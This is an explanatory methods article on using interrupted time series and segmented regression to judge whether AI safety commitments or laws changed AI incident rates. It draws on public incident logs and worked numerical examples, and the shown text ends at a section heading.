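# Interrupted time series for judging whether an AI policy or voluntary commitment changed incident rates

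## The question, the incident logs and the dates

An interrupted time series is a study design for judging whether an event on a known date, such as a new law, changed something that people were already measuring. The analyst estimates the trend up to that date, extends it, and compares it with what happened next. Health researchers often use the design for policies that reach a whole country or hospital system at once, when no group can be kept under the old rules for comparison. AI policy presents a similar problem, because a company or government makes a safety commitment on a known date and people later want to know whether AI incidents fell.

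Comparing the average monthly count for the year before a commitment with the average for the year after is reliable only if the count would otherwise have stayed flat, and AI incident counts have been rising. Suppose a log gains 20 incidents in its first month, 21 in the second, and one more each month for two years, and a commitment made after month 12 has no effect. The average is 25.5 a month before the commitment and 37.5 after it, so the commitment would appear to have caused a 47 percent rise. If the commitment instead prevented five incidents in every later month, the later average would be 32.5. That is still 27 percent above the earlier average, so the commitment would appear to have failed.

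An interrupted time series compares later incident counts with the earlier trend instead of the earlier average. For the useless commitment, the trend carried forward predicts 32 incidents in month 13 and 43 in month 24. The observed counts match, so the estimated effect is zero. For the commitment that works, every later month is five incidents below the extended trend line. That line stands in for the counterfactual, meaning what the series would have been without the policy. The counterfactual cannot be observed, so the design depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed at the interruption date, when the policy begins to act. The series with the useless commitment, which has 12 months on each side of that date and no true effect, is called the 24-month example here. Real counts would scatter around its straight line, and that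 scatter causes most of the problems.

### What counts as an incident

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the field still split over whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not.

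The AI Incident Database (AIID) currently defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The editors' working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record public allegations and do not rule on them. The OECD separates actual harm from potential harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A third log, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), includes sudden events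 that become public and cause or potentially cause harm.

These choices can decide the answer to a policy question. Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm, which goes into the AIID, when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually don't count it when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. So a commitment that led companies to build in automatic shut-offs would lower the AIID count, while one that led them to station a worker at the power switch might not change it. Both commitments would lower a count based on the OECD's definition of an incident.

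### The three main logs

An incident log is a public database of AI incidents that its operators compile mostly from media reports and submissions. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs one called the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a source document, which the database calls a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. By May 2026 the database had gathered 6,173 reports, according to AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 1,460 incidents, which works out to roughly four reports per incident. Counting reports therefore measures press coverage rather than the number of incidents.

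New incidents have been arriving faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026 added 108 for the next three months, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 had 148 for May to July, ending at number 1618. By late November the numbering had reached at least 1836, which appears on AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page. (The highest number is not quite a total, because editors merge duplicates.)

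Some of that may be a rise in incidents, but the additions also depend on what a very small staff had time to look for. The contributor list on the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the database in mid-2026. The May to July batch contains at least 15 entries about Kosovo because Atherton noticed manipulated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

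A monthly series should therefore use the date of the event, not the date of the entry. The AIID records both. Under its editors' rules, the incident date is the day of the event if known, then the day harm first occurred, then a filing or first-report date, and the publication date only as a last resort. Sorted by incident date, the Kosovo entries are spread over August 2025 to May 2026. Counts for past months keep changing, however. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes yearly AIID counts, warns that the figures for earlier years may still change.

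The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds cases automatically. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and merge those that look alike. AIM is far larger than the AIID, with about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, according to the OECD's figures. Its total can also fall. It was about 17,104 when the newest entry was from 19 August and about 17,048 four weeks later, presumably because someone removed or merged entries. By 4 October it had risen to about 18,100.

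Two features of AIM affect before-and-after comparisons. First, the OECD introduced the present method in November 2024 and has been re-annotating older entries to match. Until that is complete, the change of method interrupts the series six months after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in the middle of the year an analyst would want to study. Second, AIM includes hazards, which involved no actual harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards made up more than a third of the entries. One hazard from early October 2026 is a speech in which the head of SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, warned a forum in Kyoto about superintelligent AI. A summit with many such speeches could raise the total in the same month that governments and companies sign a commitment, so an analyst who wants to study harm has to drop the hazards first.

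AIAAIC's staff and volunteers curate its repository by hand from public sources. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report that it contains over 2,000 incidents. They analyzed 1,478 of its entries, along with 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from AIM. Because AIAAIC's repository includes controversies, it is broader than the AIID but less suited to counting harmful events.

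### Mandatory records

A mandatory record holds events that operators must report by law, whether or not journalists cover them. The best AI example is in California, where every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV also publishes the miles these vehicles drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, use the collision reports and mileage as a benchmark for the AIID, because together they give collisions per mile. The AIID's autonomous-vehicle series is sparse by comparison, with 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and none in 57 percent of the months. Even a log with well over a thousand incidents can contain very few of the kind that a policy was meant to prevent.

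Outside driving, mandatory reporting specific to AI is narrow. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents" at the developers of the most capable models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026. They add that the EU authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive and that the two American laws require no public disclosure. Outside researchers therefore cannot build a monthly series from these reports, and a series of California's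 critical incidents may be mostly zeros.

Aviation has had the same division for decades. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA collects voluntary safety reports from the industry and states that they cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. For AI, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggested a mandatory repository under US federal oversight, which would collect first-hand reports that officials could investigate.

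### Counts, rates and odd months

A count is the number of incidents in a month. A rate is that count divided by exposure, the amount of AI use that could cause incidents, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count combines how often use ends in harm, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report the harm. If use doubles in a year, harm per use falls by 25 percent, and each harmful event becomes 20 percent more likely to be logged, the count rises by 80 percent even though the technology has become safer.

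For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows the exposure. The OECD offers a rough substitute by noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But a month with many product launches would increase AI news coverage and lower that share without making anyone safer.

A single entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, because some summarise a problem across many users. The increase was therefore sixfold when counted in entries, but many thousandfold when counted in estimated harms.

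An outlier is a month whose count lies far from the trend. In incident logs, outliers are typically bursts, which are months with unusually high counts because of media attention, a batch of added entries or a real cluster of events. Autocorrelation is the tendency of one month's deviation from the trend to resemble the previous month's. For instance, a scandal could cause it by keeping reporters looking for similar cases for months. With only a dozen months of data on each side of a date, either an outlier or autocorrelation can be mistaken for a policy effect.

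### Which date?

The design needs one interruption date, but AI interventions tend to have several possible dates. The five interventions below differ in type and in how clear their start dates are.

| Intervention | Announcement | Legal status | Change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023, with seven AI companies | Never binding | No common deadline |
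| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 21 May 2024, with 16 companies | Never binding | Safety frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law on intimate images published without consent, deepfakes included | Passed Congress 28 April 2025 | Signed 19 May 2025; criminal ban in force at once | Platforms' duty to remove images from 19 May 2026 |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chatbot conversations for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | Company rule | Daily time limit first, full ban by 25 November 2025 |
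| Suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in California | 24 October 2023 | Regulator's order, effective the same day | Cruise halted driverless service nationwide on 26 October |

The voluntary commitments are the hardest to assign a date to, because companies may change their conduct before or after they sign. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks of the kind promised in Seoul well before the May 2024 summit, in September and December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before it. Other signatories had until February 2025. If the Seoul commitments changed conduct, they probably did so gradually over more than a year, with no visible step in May 2024. They also concerned severe risks from the most advanced models, whereas scams, political influence operations and errors in legal and other formal records make up 71 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's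 May to July batch. There is therefore little reason to expect the commitments to change that total.

Laws have firmer dates, but more of them. An analyst of the TAKE IT DOWN Act could justify placing the interruption in May 2025, when publishing the images became a federal crime, or in May 2026, when platforms had to start taking them down on request. Two of Atherton's entries in the log concern prosecutions under the Act, and their recorded incident dates are exactly the two statutory dates, 19 May 2025 and 19 May 2026. These dates may come from the legal proceedings rather than the conduct. Whatever the reason, using them as recorded adds an extra event to the series at each possible interruption.

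The Cruise suspension has the clearest date of the five, but its effect is still hard to interpret. Cruise's driverless collisions stopped because its driverless cars were no longer on the road, so the drop doesn't measure safety per mile. The regulator was also responding to the incidents being counted, since it acted three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. When an unusually bad month prompts an intervention, the following months are likely to look better even if the intervention has no effect.

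The analyst has to choose the date before looking at the counts. Someone who tests the dates of the announcement, the signature and the entry into force, then reports whichever gives the largest drop, has three chances to find an effect in a series that has none, such as the 24-month example.

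## How segmented regression estimates a change at a known date

Segmented regression is the usual way to estimate an effect from an interrupted time series. The analyst fits one straight line to the months before the interruption date and another to the months after it, then compares the second line with an extension of the first.

The method came to policy research from psychology. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, trace the estimation theory to a 1958 article by the economist Richard Quandt, and its use on interrupted series to the psychologist Dean Simonton in 1977. Psychologists of that period were developing quasi-experiments, which are designs for cases where nobody can assign the treatment at random. Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted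 time series studies in medication use research*, explained the regression to health researchers using a case from New Hampshire. From September 1981, the state's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes, paid for at most three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who had been taking three or more drugs, the average fell immediately from about five prescriptions a month to fewer than three. In the sixth month of the cap it was 2.8, which was 46 percent below the 5.2 expected if the earlier level had continued. The method is now routine in research on medication use. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, found 153 such studies from 2021.

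### The model and its two lines

For a monthly count, the model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Dₜ + β₃·(t − T)·Dₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the count in month t, and T is the first month after the interruption. Dₜ is 0 before month T and 1 from month T on. The line before the interruption has slope β₁ and would pass through β₀ at month 0. β₂ is the level change, the gap in month T between the new line and the old line carried forward. β₃ is the slope change, the monthly trend after the interruption minus the trend before it. εₜ is the month's deviation from its line. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* credits this way of writing the model to the statisticians Huitema and McKean.

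Before month T the switch is off, so the equation reduces to the straight line β₀ + β₁·t. From month T on, the line has slope β₁ + β₃ and starts β₂ above or below the earlier line, extended to that month. The four coefficients give each segment its own height and slope, so ordinary least squares (which picks the lines with the smallest sum of squared deviations) fits the same two lines as two separate regressions would. A single equation has the advantage of estimating the two changes directly and pooling the scatter from both segments to calculate standard errors. The counterfactual depends only on the earlier segment, which is one reason a single burst near the interruption can distort the results so much.

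The estimated effect k months after month T is β₂ + β₃·k. Dividing it by the value that the pre-T trend projects for the same month expresses it as a percentage.

A re-analysis of English ambulance care shows why the trend before a change needs its own line. The original researchers fitted one trend through the whole study period and concluded that a quality program had improved care for heart attacks and strokes. Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues fitted separate lines to the same data for the periods before and after the program began, in *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (2014). The odds that a stroke patient received the full recommended care were already rising by 5 percent a month before the program. They rose by an extra 2 percent a month afterwards, but that increase could easily have been chance (95 percent confidence interval −3 to +7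 percent).

### The 24-month example, fitted

From here on, the 24-month example has smaller counts than the perfectly straight series that introduced it, and some scatter:

- Months 1–12: 5, 4, 8, 5, 9, 8, 9, 12, 10, 15, 13, 16
- Months 13–24: 17, 16, 20, 17, 21, 20, 21, 24, 22, 27, 25, 28

The commitment starts in month 13 and still has no effect on the counts. In the first year, the average count is 9.5 and the average month number is 6.5. To get the slope, we multiply each month's difference from 6.5 by its count's difference from 9.5, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared month differences. Both sums are 143, so the slope is 1. The line is 3 + t, where t is the month number, and it reaches 16 in month 13. Every count in the second year is 12 higher than the count a year earlier, so the second line also has slope 1 and is at 16 in month 13. The estimated level change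 and slope change are both 0, which is correct.

The uncertainty takes a little more work. The squared deviations from the two lines add up to 48. Dividing by 20 (24 months minus four estimated coefficients) gives a variance of 2.4 and a residual standard deviation of 1.55. Wang and colleagues give the variance of the level change as

σ² × [ Σ(t − T)² / (m·S) over the earlier months + Σ(t − T)² / (n·S′) over the later months ]

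where σ² is the residual variance, m and n are the numbers of months in the two segments, and S and S′ are the sums of squared distances from each segment's average month. In the example that is 2.4 × (650/1716 + 506/1716) = 1.62, and its square root, the standard error, is 1.27. The earlier segment contributes more than half because its line has to reach one month beyond its data.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the level change therefore runs from about −2.7 to +2.7 incidents, or 17 percent of the expected 16 in either direction. A commitment that prevented a tenth of incidents from its first month could easily go undetected. Estimates for later months are less precise because the effect of any error in the slopes grows every month. The estimated effect in month 24 has a standard error of 2.46, nearly twice that in month 13. The prediction intervals in *Let Time Tell* (2026) similarly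 widen as the projection moves away from the data.

A common minimum is twelve monthly data points on each side of the change, which allows a check for seasonal patterns but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Wagner and colleagues repeat this recommendation but warn that it isn't based on a power calculation. The median study surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had 48 time points.

### A second version of the level coefficient

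Some analysts write the last term as β₃·t·Dₜ, without subtracting T. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the same model, with the same two lines and the same slope change. Only the meaning of β₂ changes. It becomes the gap between the lines at month 0, before the data begin, so the level change is β₂ + β₃·T.

In the 24-month example both versions give 0, because the lines coincide everywhere. Suppose instead that the commitment had halved the growth in incidents from month 13, from 1 a month to 0.5, with no immediate effect. The level change is still 0. But the second line is flatter, and extended back to month 0 it is 6.5 above the first, so the uncentered β₂ is +6.5. Someone who mistook that for the level change would wrongly conclude that a helpful commitment had immediately caused 6.5 extra incidents. The uncentered coefficient is also less precise, with a standard error of 2.62 instead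 of 1.27 in the 24-month example.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the loss of precision with hospital admissions for acute coronary events in Sicily, before and after Italy banned smoking in indoor public places in January 2005. The level change was a drop of 0.25 admissions per 1,000 people (p = 0.002). The difference in intercepts was similar, at −0.29, but its p-value was 0.18, so an analyst who mistook it for the level change would have missed a clear drop.

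One source of the mistake is *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a tutorial for newcomers to the method, which printed the uncentered equation and described β₂ as the level change. A corrigendum (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) replaced it with the centered equation. Zhang and colleagues found that only 60 of their 153 studies reported the equation, and that 15 of those misinterpreted the coefficient.

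*Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this misreading. It uses voluntary US reports of health problems after vaccination, which resemble the reports in an AI incident log. It measures how many reports per 100,000 mentioned hearing problems, and gives the immediate rise after the first COVID-19 vaccine authorization as 2,317. But the equation is uncentered, so 2,317 is the gap between the old and new trend lines at quarter 0, and the authorization falls in quarter 12. The slope change is −119.5 a quarter, so the level change at authorization is 2,317 − 12 × 119.5, or about 883. That is still a large rise, 66 percent above the old line, but one of the paper's count models put the immediate increase at a factor of 7, a figure probably inflated by the same misreading.

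Even the centered version leaves a choice of which month to treat as zero. Wagner and colleagues numbered the first month of the cap 1, so their level change is the gap in the last month before the cap. Numbering it 0 would give the gap in the first month of the cap instead. The two differ by one month's slope change, which was only 0.03 prescriptions in New Hampshire but matters more when the slope changes sharply. *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, by the textbook author who blogs as nickchk, simulated a jump of 10 percentage points in unemployment followed by a quick recovery, and got a coefficient of 10.7. For straight lines, it proposes adding β₁, β₂ and β₃, which gives the full change from the last month before the intervention to the first month after. That sum includes one month of the old trend, so it would be 1, not 0, for the useless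 commitment in the 24-month example. A comparison with the counterfactual should leave out β₁ and add only β₂ and β₃.

### Choosing the form of effect

The full model allows for both a level change and a slope change. A policy might produce only one of these, or a different kind of change, and each possibility needs a different version of the equation.

| Form of effect | When an analyst might expect it | Change to the model |
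|---|---|---|
| Step | A company blocks a feature for all users on one day | Leave out β₃ |
| Gradual | Developers adopt a safety practice one after another | Leave out β₂ |
| Step and gradual | A ban starts on one day and enforcement keeps improving | Keep both |
| Delayed | A law gives platforms a year to comply | Move T to the later date |
| Temporary | Companies take extra care while a summit is in the news | Switch Dₜ back to 0 after a set number of months |

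Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that analysts choose the form of the effect from what they know about the intervention, before looking at the outcome. The Italian researchers behind the smoking data, for example, assumed a step with no delay because earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risk from passive smoking disappears quickly. If analysts choose the form afterwards, random variation can determine their choice, as it can with the interruption date. A few low counts just after the date look like a temporary effect, and a few at the end of the series look like a gradual one. An analyst who ran four independent tests at the 5 percent level on a series with no effect would have a 19 percent chance of at least one false finding. Tests of different forms on the same counts overlap, so the chance is lower, but still above 5 percent.

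Zhang and colleagues found that 139 of the 153 studies fitted both a level change and a slope change, but only 21 gave a reason for their choice of model. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese study, provides an example of such a reason. Its researchers expected a warning label to cause an immediate drop in prescriptions, because doctors would avoid prescribing to high-risk patients, and then slower growth as doctors became more careful.

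Fitting both changes by default is risky for a short series, because it reduces precision and helps little if the real effect is delayed. A model with the wrong form can also show an effect that isn't there. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating effects of health policy interventions using interrupted time-series analyses*, simulated 18 years of monthly death rates with a policy that took two years to work fully. In one scenario, the policy prevented one death in its first 12 months. A model with an immediate step estimated 45 prevented deaths on average, with a wide interval that included zero, while a model with the correct two-year phase-in estimated 0.

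A phase-in like this, or any other time when the policy is only partly in force, is a transition period. The simplest treatment is to drop those months. Wagner and colleagues suggest either doing this or, if there are enough data, modeling them as a separate third segment. Dropping months makes the estimated level change less precise, because the pre-policy line has to extend across the gap. If the analyst left out months 13 to 15 of the 24-month example and measured the level change in month 16, its standard error would rise from 1.27 to about 1.62, assuming the same scatter.

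The alternative is to keep the months and phase the effect in. In a six-month transition, Dₜ would be 1/6 in the first month, 2/6 in the second, and so on, reaching 1 in the sixth month and staying there. In *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this and several curved versions on births in Ethiopian health centers after the government made deliveries free. Their estimates of the long-term effect depended heavily on the length of the transition. When nobody knows how the rollout went, they suggest choosing the length that fits the data best, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against using outcome data to make this kind of choice. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had 108 months of data, and someone with only 24 should take the length from documents instead. For example, signatories at the Seoul summit had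 nine months to publish their safety frameworks, though a nine-month transition would still use up most of a one-year follow-up.

### Counts, exposure and percentage changes

Straight lines have two drawbacks for incident counts. They can fall below zero, and they describe a policy's effect as a fixed number of incidents even when the total is growing quickly. The usual alternative is a log-linear count model:

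log E(Yₜ) = log(Nₜ) + β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Dₜ + β₃·(t − T)·Dₜ

E(Yₜ) is the expected count and Nₜ is the exposure in month t. The log(Nₜ) term, called an offset, has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count, and the other terms describe incidents per unit of use. The Japanese study used the number of people in its insurance database as its exposure because enrollment was growing. The simplest way to fit the model is Poisson regression, which assumes the variance of each count equals its expected value. Negative binomial models relax that assumption.

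The coefficients are now on a log scale, so β₂ corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1). Lopez Bernal and colleagues fitted a step to the Sicilian admissions with population as the offset and got a rate ratio of 0.894, which corresponds to β₂ = −0.112, a fall of 11 percent. If the slope also changes, the percentage effect k months after month T is 100 × (exp(β₂ + β₃·k) − 1). If β₂ were −0.10 and β₃ were −0.02, incidents would be 10 percent below the counterfactual in the first month and 27 percent below it eleven months later.

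An offset adjusts for exposure only as well as it measures exposure. Wu and colleagues divided by the total number of vaccine reports, which rose 9.7-fold between the periods before and after the authorization. Reports of rashes rose 5.3-fold, so they fell as a share of all reports. The OECD's share of all AI news has the same weakness. Without an offset, β₂ and β₃ describe changes in the count, including those caused by changes in how much people use AI.

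Logs also change the counterfactual, because a straight line on a log scale is exponential growth. This can affect the estimate more than the policy does. In the 24-month example, Poisson regression with no offset gives growth of 11 percent a month before the commitment and 5 percent after it. Although the commitment did nothing, incidents are then estimated to be 8 percent below the counterfactual in month 13 and 53 percent below it by month 24. Fitting straight lines to exponential growth can also produce a false effect. If incidents double every year without interruption, from 10 a month at the start, the fitted lines have a slope of 0.85 in the first year and 1.70 in the second, so the commitment appears to have doubled the monthly growth.

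The first year of data is not enough to tell which version is right. In the 24-month example, the exponential curve fits the first 12 counts slightly better than the straight line, with squared deviations of 22.7 against 24. But the curve predicts 59 incidents for month 24, while the line predicts 27. For a fast-growing incident log, an analyst with one year of earlier data should report both versions and claim an effect only if it appears in both.

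### What has to be true

Fitting the model requires almost no assumptions. The coefficients simply describe how two lines differ, and *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) criticizes these models for providing "descriptive contrasts" instead of properly defined causal effects. To say that the policy caused the difference, an analyst has to believe the following:

1. Without the policy, the process behind the earlier counts would have continued unchanged, which *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) treats as the basis of the whole design. The fitted trend must also have the right shape, including any seasonal pattern.
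2. The policy did not affect the months before the interruption date. New Hampshire's patients broke this rule by filling 6.2 prescriptions each in the month before the cap, and Wagner and colleagues left that month out. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) recommends a check: pretend that the policy started earlier and see whether an effect appears before the real date. Moving the date back to the announcement is another option.
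3. Nothing else that affects incidents changed at about the same time, such as another law or the release of a popular new model. A comparison series that the policy could not have affected can help here.
4. People found, defined and recorded incidents in the same way throughout. The OECD monitor's change of method violates this.
5. The policy was really in force in the months when Dₜ is 1. A company that signs a commitment and changes nothing makes the later segment a test of signing, not of safer conduct.
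6. The policy did not change the exposure or any other variable that the analyst adjusts for. If a rule prevents harm by reducing use, dividing by use removes that part of the benefit.

None of these can be proved from the series alone. Even the check with an earlier date can reveal a problem but not rule one out, and with 12 earlier months it will miss most problems.

The standard errors depend on a second set of assumptions. If these fail, an analyst can correctly attribute a change to the policy but be far too confident about its size. Meeting them does not rule out that something else caused the change.

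1. The deviations are independent of each other. Under the simplest form of autocorrelation, each deviation equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, where ρ lies between −1 and 1. Positive values usually make the ordinary standard errors too small. (The invented deviations in the 24-month example mostly alternate in sign, so 1.27 is if anything too large.)
2. The scatter has the size the model assumes. Ordinary least squares assumes equal scatter in every month, although larger counts usually vary more. Poisson regression allows for that, but overdispersion, meaning more variation than a Poisson distribution allows, makes its standard errors too small.
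3. In a short series analyzed by least squares, the deviations roughly follow a normal distribution. With hundreds of months, departures from it mostly average out. With 24 they may not, and the confidence interval of ±2.7 depends on it.

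## What a reporting burst and non-normal errors do to the result

The fitted lines in the 24-month example do not depend on the monthly deviations being normal, though the confidence interval of ±2.7 incidents does. Least squares calculates each coefficient as a weighted sum of the counts, with weights that depend only on the month numbers. If each month's deviation averages zero over many repetitions of history, the error in the weighted sum does too, so the estimated level change is unbiased even if the deviations are lopsided or occasionally very large.

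Normality matters for the test of the level change, which divides the estimated change by its standard error to get a t-statistic. The standard error is estimated from the same 24 counts. If the deviations are independent, equally variable and normal, the t-statistic follows a t-distribution exactly, here with 20 degrees of freedom, however short the series. A commitment with no effect then gives a t-statistic beyond ±2.09 in 5 percent of series. According to *How to Address Non-normality*, regression needs normal errors only for this kind of inference, and only when the sample is not large.

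By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is approximately normal even when the values are not. Lumley, Diehr and colleagues (2002) demonstrated this in *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets* with the outpatient costs of 6,918 people in a Washington State insurance plan. Costs were extremely skewed, ranging from $0 to $22,452 a year with a mean of $389, yet the averages of random samples of 65 people were close to normal. But the estimate of a level change gives some months far more weight than others, and the theorem fails if one month dominates.

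### When a large sample is large enough

Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, worked out the exact condition, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives it with a proof. Suppose the errors are independent draws from one non-normal distribution with mean zero and finite variance. Then every weighted combination of the least-squares coefficients approaches a normal distribution if and only if

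max hᵢ → 0

where hᵢ is the leverage of month i, the weight that its count has in its own fitted value. For a line fitted to m consecutive months,

hⱼ = 1/m + (j − j̄)² / S

where j̄ is the average month number and S is the sum of squared distances from it. In the 24-month example, leverage is 0.085 in the middle of each year and 0.295 in the first and last months.

In the proof, the error in any combination of coefficients is a weighted sum of the monthly errors. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, no month's squared weight can exceed its leverage. So when the largest leverage shrinks to zero, each month's contribution becomes negligible and the central limit theorem applies. By contrast, the fitted value for the highest-leverage month includes that month's own error multiplied by its leverage, h. If h stays at 0.3 however much data the analyst adds, three-tenths of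 one non-normal error remains in the fitted value, which keeps the fitted value's error from becoming normal.

The largest leverage in a segment of m months is (4m − 2)/(m(m + 1)), which falls from 0.295 with 12 months to 0.081 with 48. Longer segments on both sides of the interruption therefore satisfy the condition, but a long history with a short follow-up does not. With three months of data after a commitment, the largest leverage is 0.83 whether the log goes back one year or ten.

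For a series of fixed length, *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) gives a limit on how far a coefficient's distribution can be from normal. The limit is larger when the errors have heavier tails or when more of the estimate's weight falls on a single observation. In the 24-month example, month 12 accounts for 16 percent of the variance of the estimated level change, about four times what it would be if every month contributed equally.

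### Twenty extra incidents in month 12

To see what that weight does, consider how the earlier line reaches month 13. Its value there is the average of the first 12 counts plus 6.5 times the slope, because month 13 is 6.5 months past the middle of the year. Month j contributes 1/12 of its count to the average and (j − 6.5)/143 of its count to the slope. Its total weight in the projection is

wⱼ = 1/12 + (j − 6.5)(6.5)/143

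When a least-squares line is fitted to 12 monthly counts and extended to month 13, the count for month 6 has a weight of 0.06 in the projection and the count for month 12 has a weight of 0.33. The first four months have negative weights (−0.17 for month 1) because a high count early in the year lowers the line's slope and therefore the projection. In general, with m months of data before the interruption, the last of them has a weight of 4/m, so reducing that weight to 0.08 takes 48 months of data.

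If a burst adds 20 incidents to month 12, that month's count rises from 16 to 36. Everything else stays the same, and the commitment still has no effect. The projection for month 13 rises by a third of 20, from 16 to 22.7, so the estimated level change is −6.7. The burst also steepens the line fitted to the first year by 20 × 5.5/143, or 0.77 a month, so the estimated slope change is −0.77. Adding up the monthly gaps over the second year, the commitment appears to have prevented about 131 incidents, entirely because of the burst.

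The burst also makes the standard error larger. The sum of squared deviations goes from 48 to 370, and the standard error of the level change from 1.27 to 3.53. The t-statistic is −6.67/3.53 = −1.89, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. For a burst of b incidents in month 12 it is

t = −(b/3) / √[0.0337 × (48 + 2b + 0.705b²)]

As b grows, the b² term dominates the denominator, and the size of t levels off at 2.16, just above the threshold of 2.09. Any burst of 55 or more pushes it past the threshold. A month with 71 incidents where the trend predicts 15 would be obvious on a graph, so this false finding is fairly easy to catch.

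The estimate for the end of the year is easier to get wrong. The estimated effect in month 24 is −15.1 incidents with a standard error of 6.83 (t = −2.22). This is significant with the original burst of 20, and a burst of 16 would have been enough to make it significant. An analyst who reports the effect "one year on" instead of the level change is relying on the projection where it is extrapolated furthest.

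Where the burst falls decides which way the result moves:

| Month of the 20-incident burst | Level change | Slope change | t for the level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.3 | +0.77 | +0.94 |
| 6 | −1.2 | +0.07 | −0.34 |
| 12 | −6.7 | −0.77 | −1.89 |
| 13 | +5.9 | −0.77 | +1.67 |
| 18 | +2.1 | −0.07 | +0.58 |
| 24 | −2.6 | +0.77 | −0.73 |

A burst in month 13 falls on the later line, where its weight equals its leverage, 0.295. It raises the level change by 5.9, so a commitment that had no effect appears to have caused a jump in incidents. A commitment that really prevented five incidents a month would show a level change of +0.9. Misdating a batch of incidents by a few weeks, so that it crosses the interruption date, is enough to move a series from one of these rows to the other.

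The level change averages exactly zero over all 24 possible burst months, so the estimate is unbiased, but the estimate from any single series can still be wrong. Unbiasedness also requires the timing of bursts to be unrelated to the interruption date. This condition fails when a bad month prompts the intervention, as in the Cruise case. The estimate is then biased toward finding a benefit, and averaging many similar studies would not remove the bias.

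### Is normality really the least important assumption?

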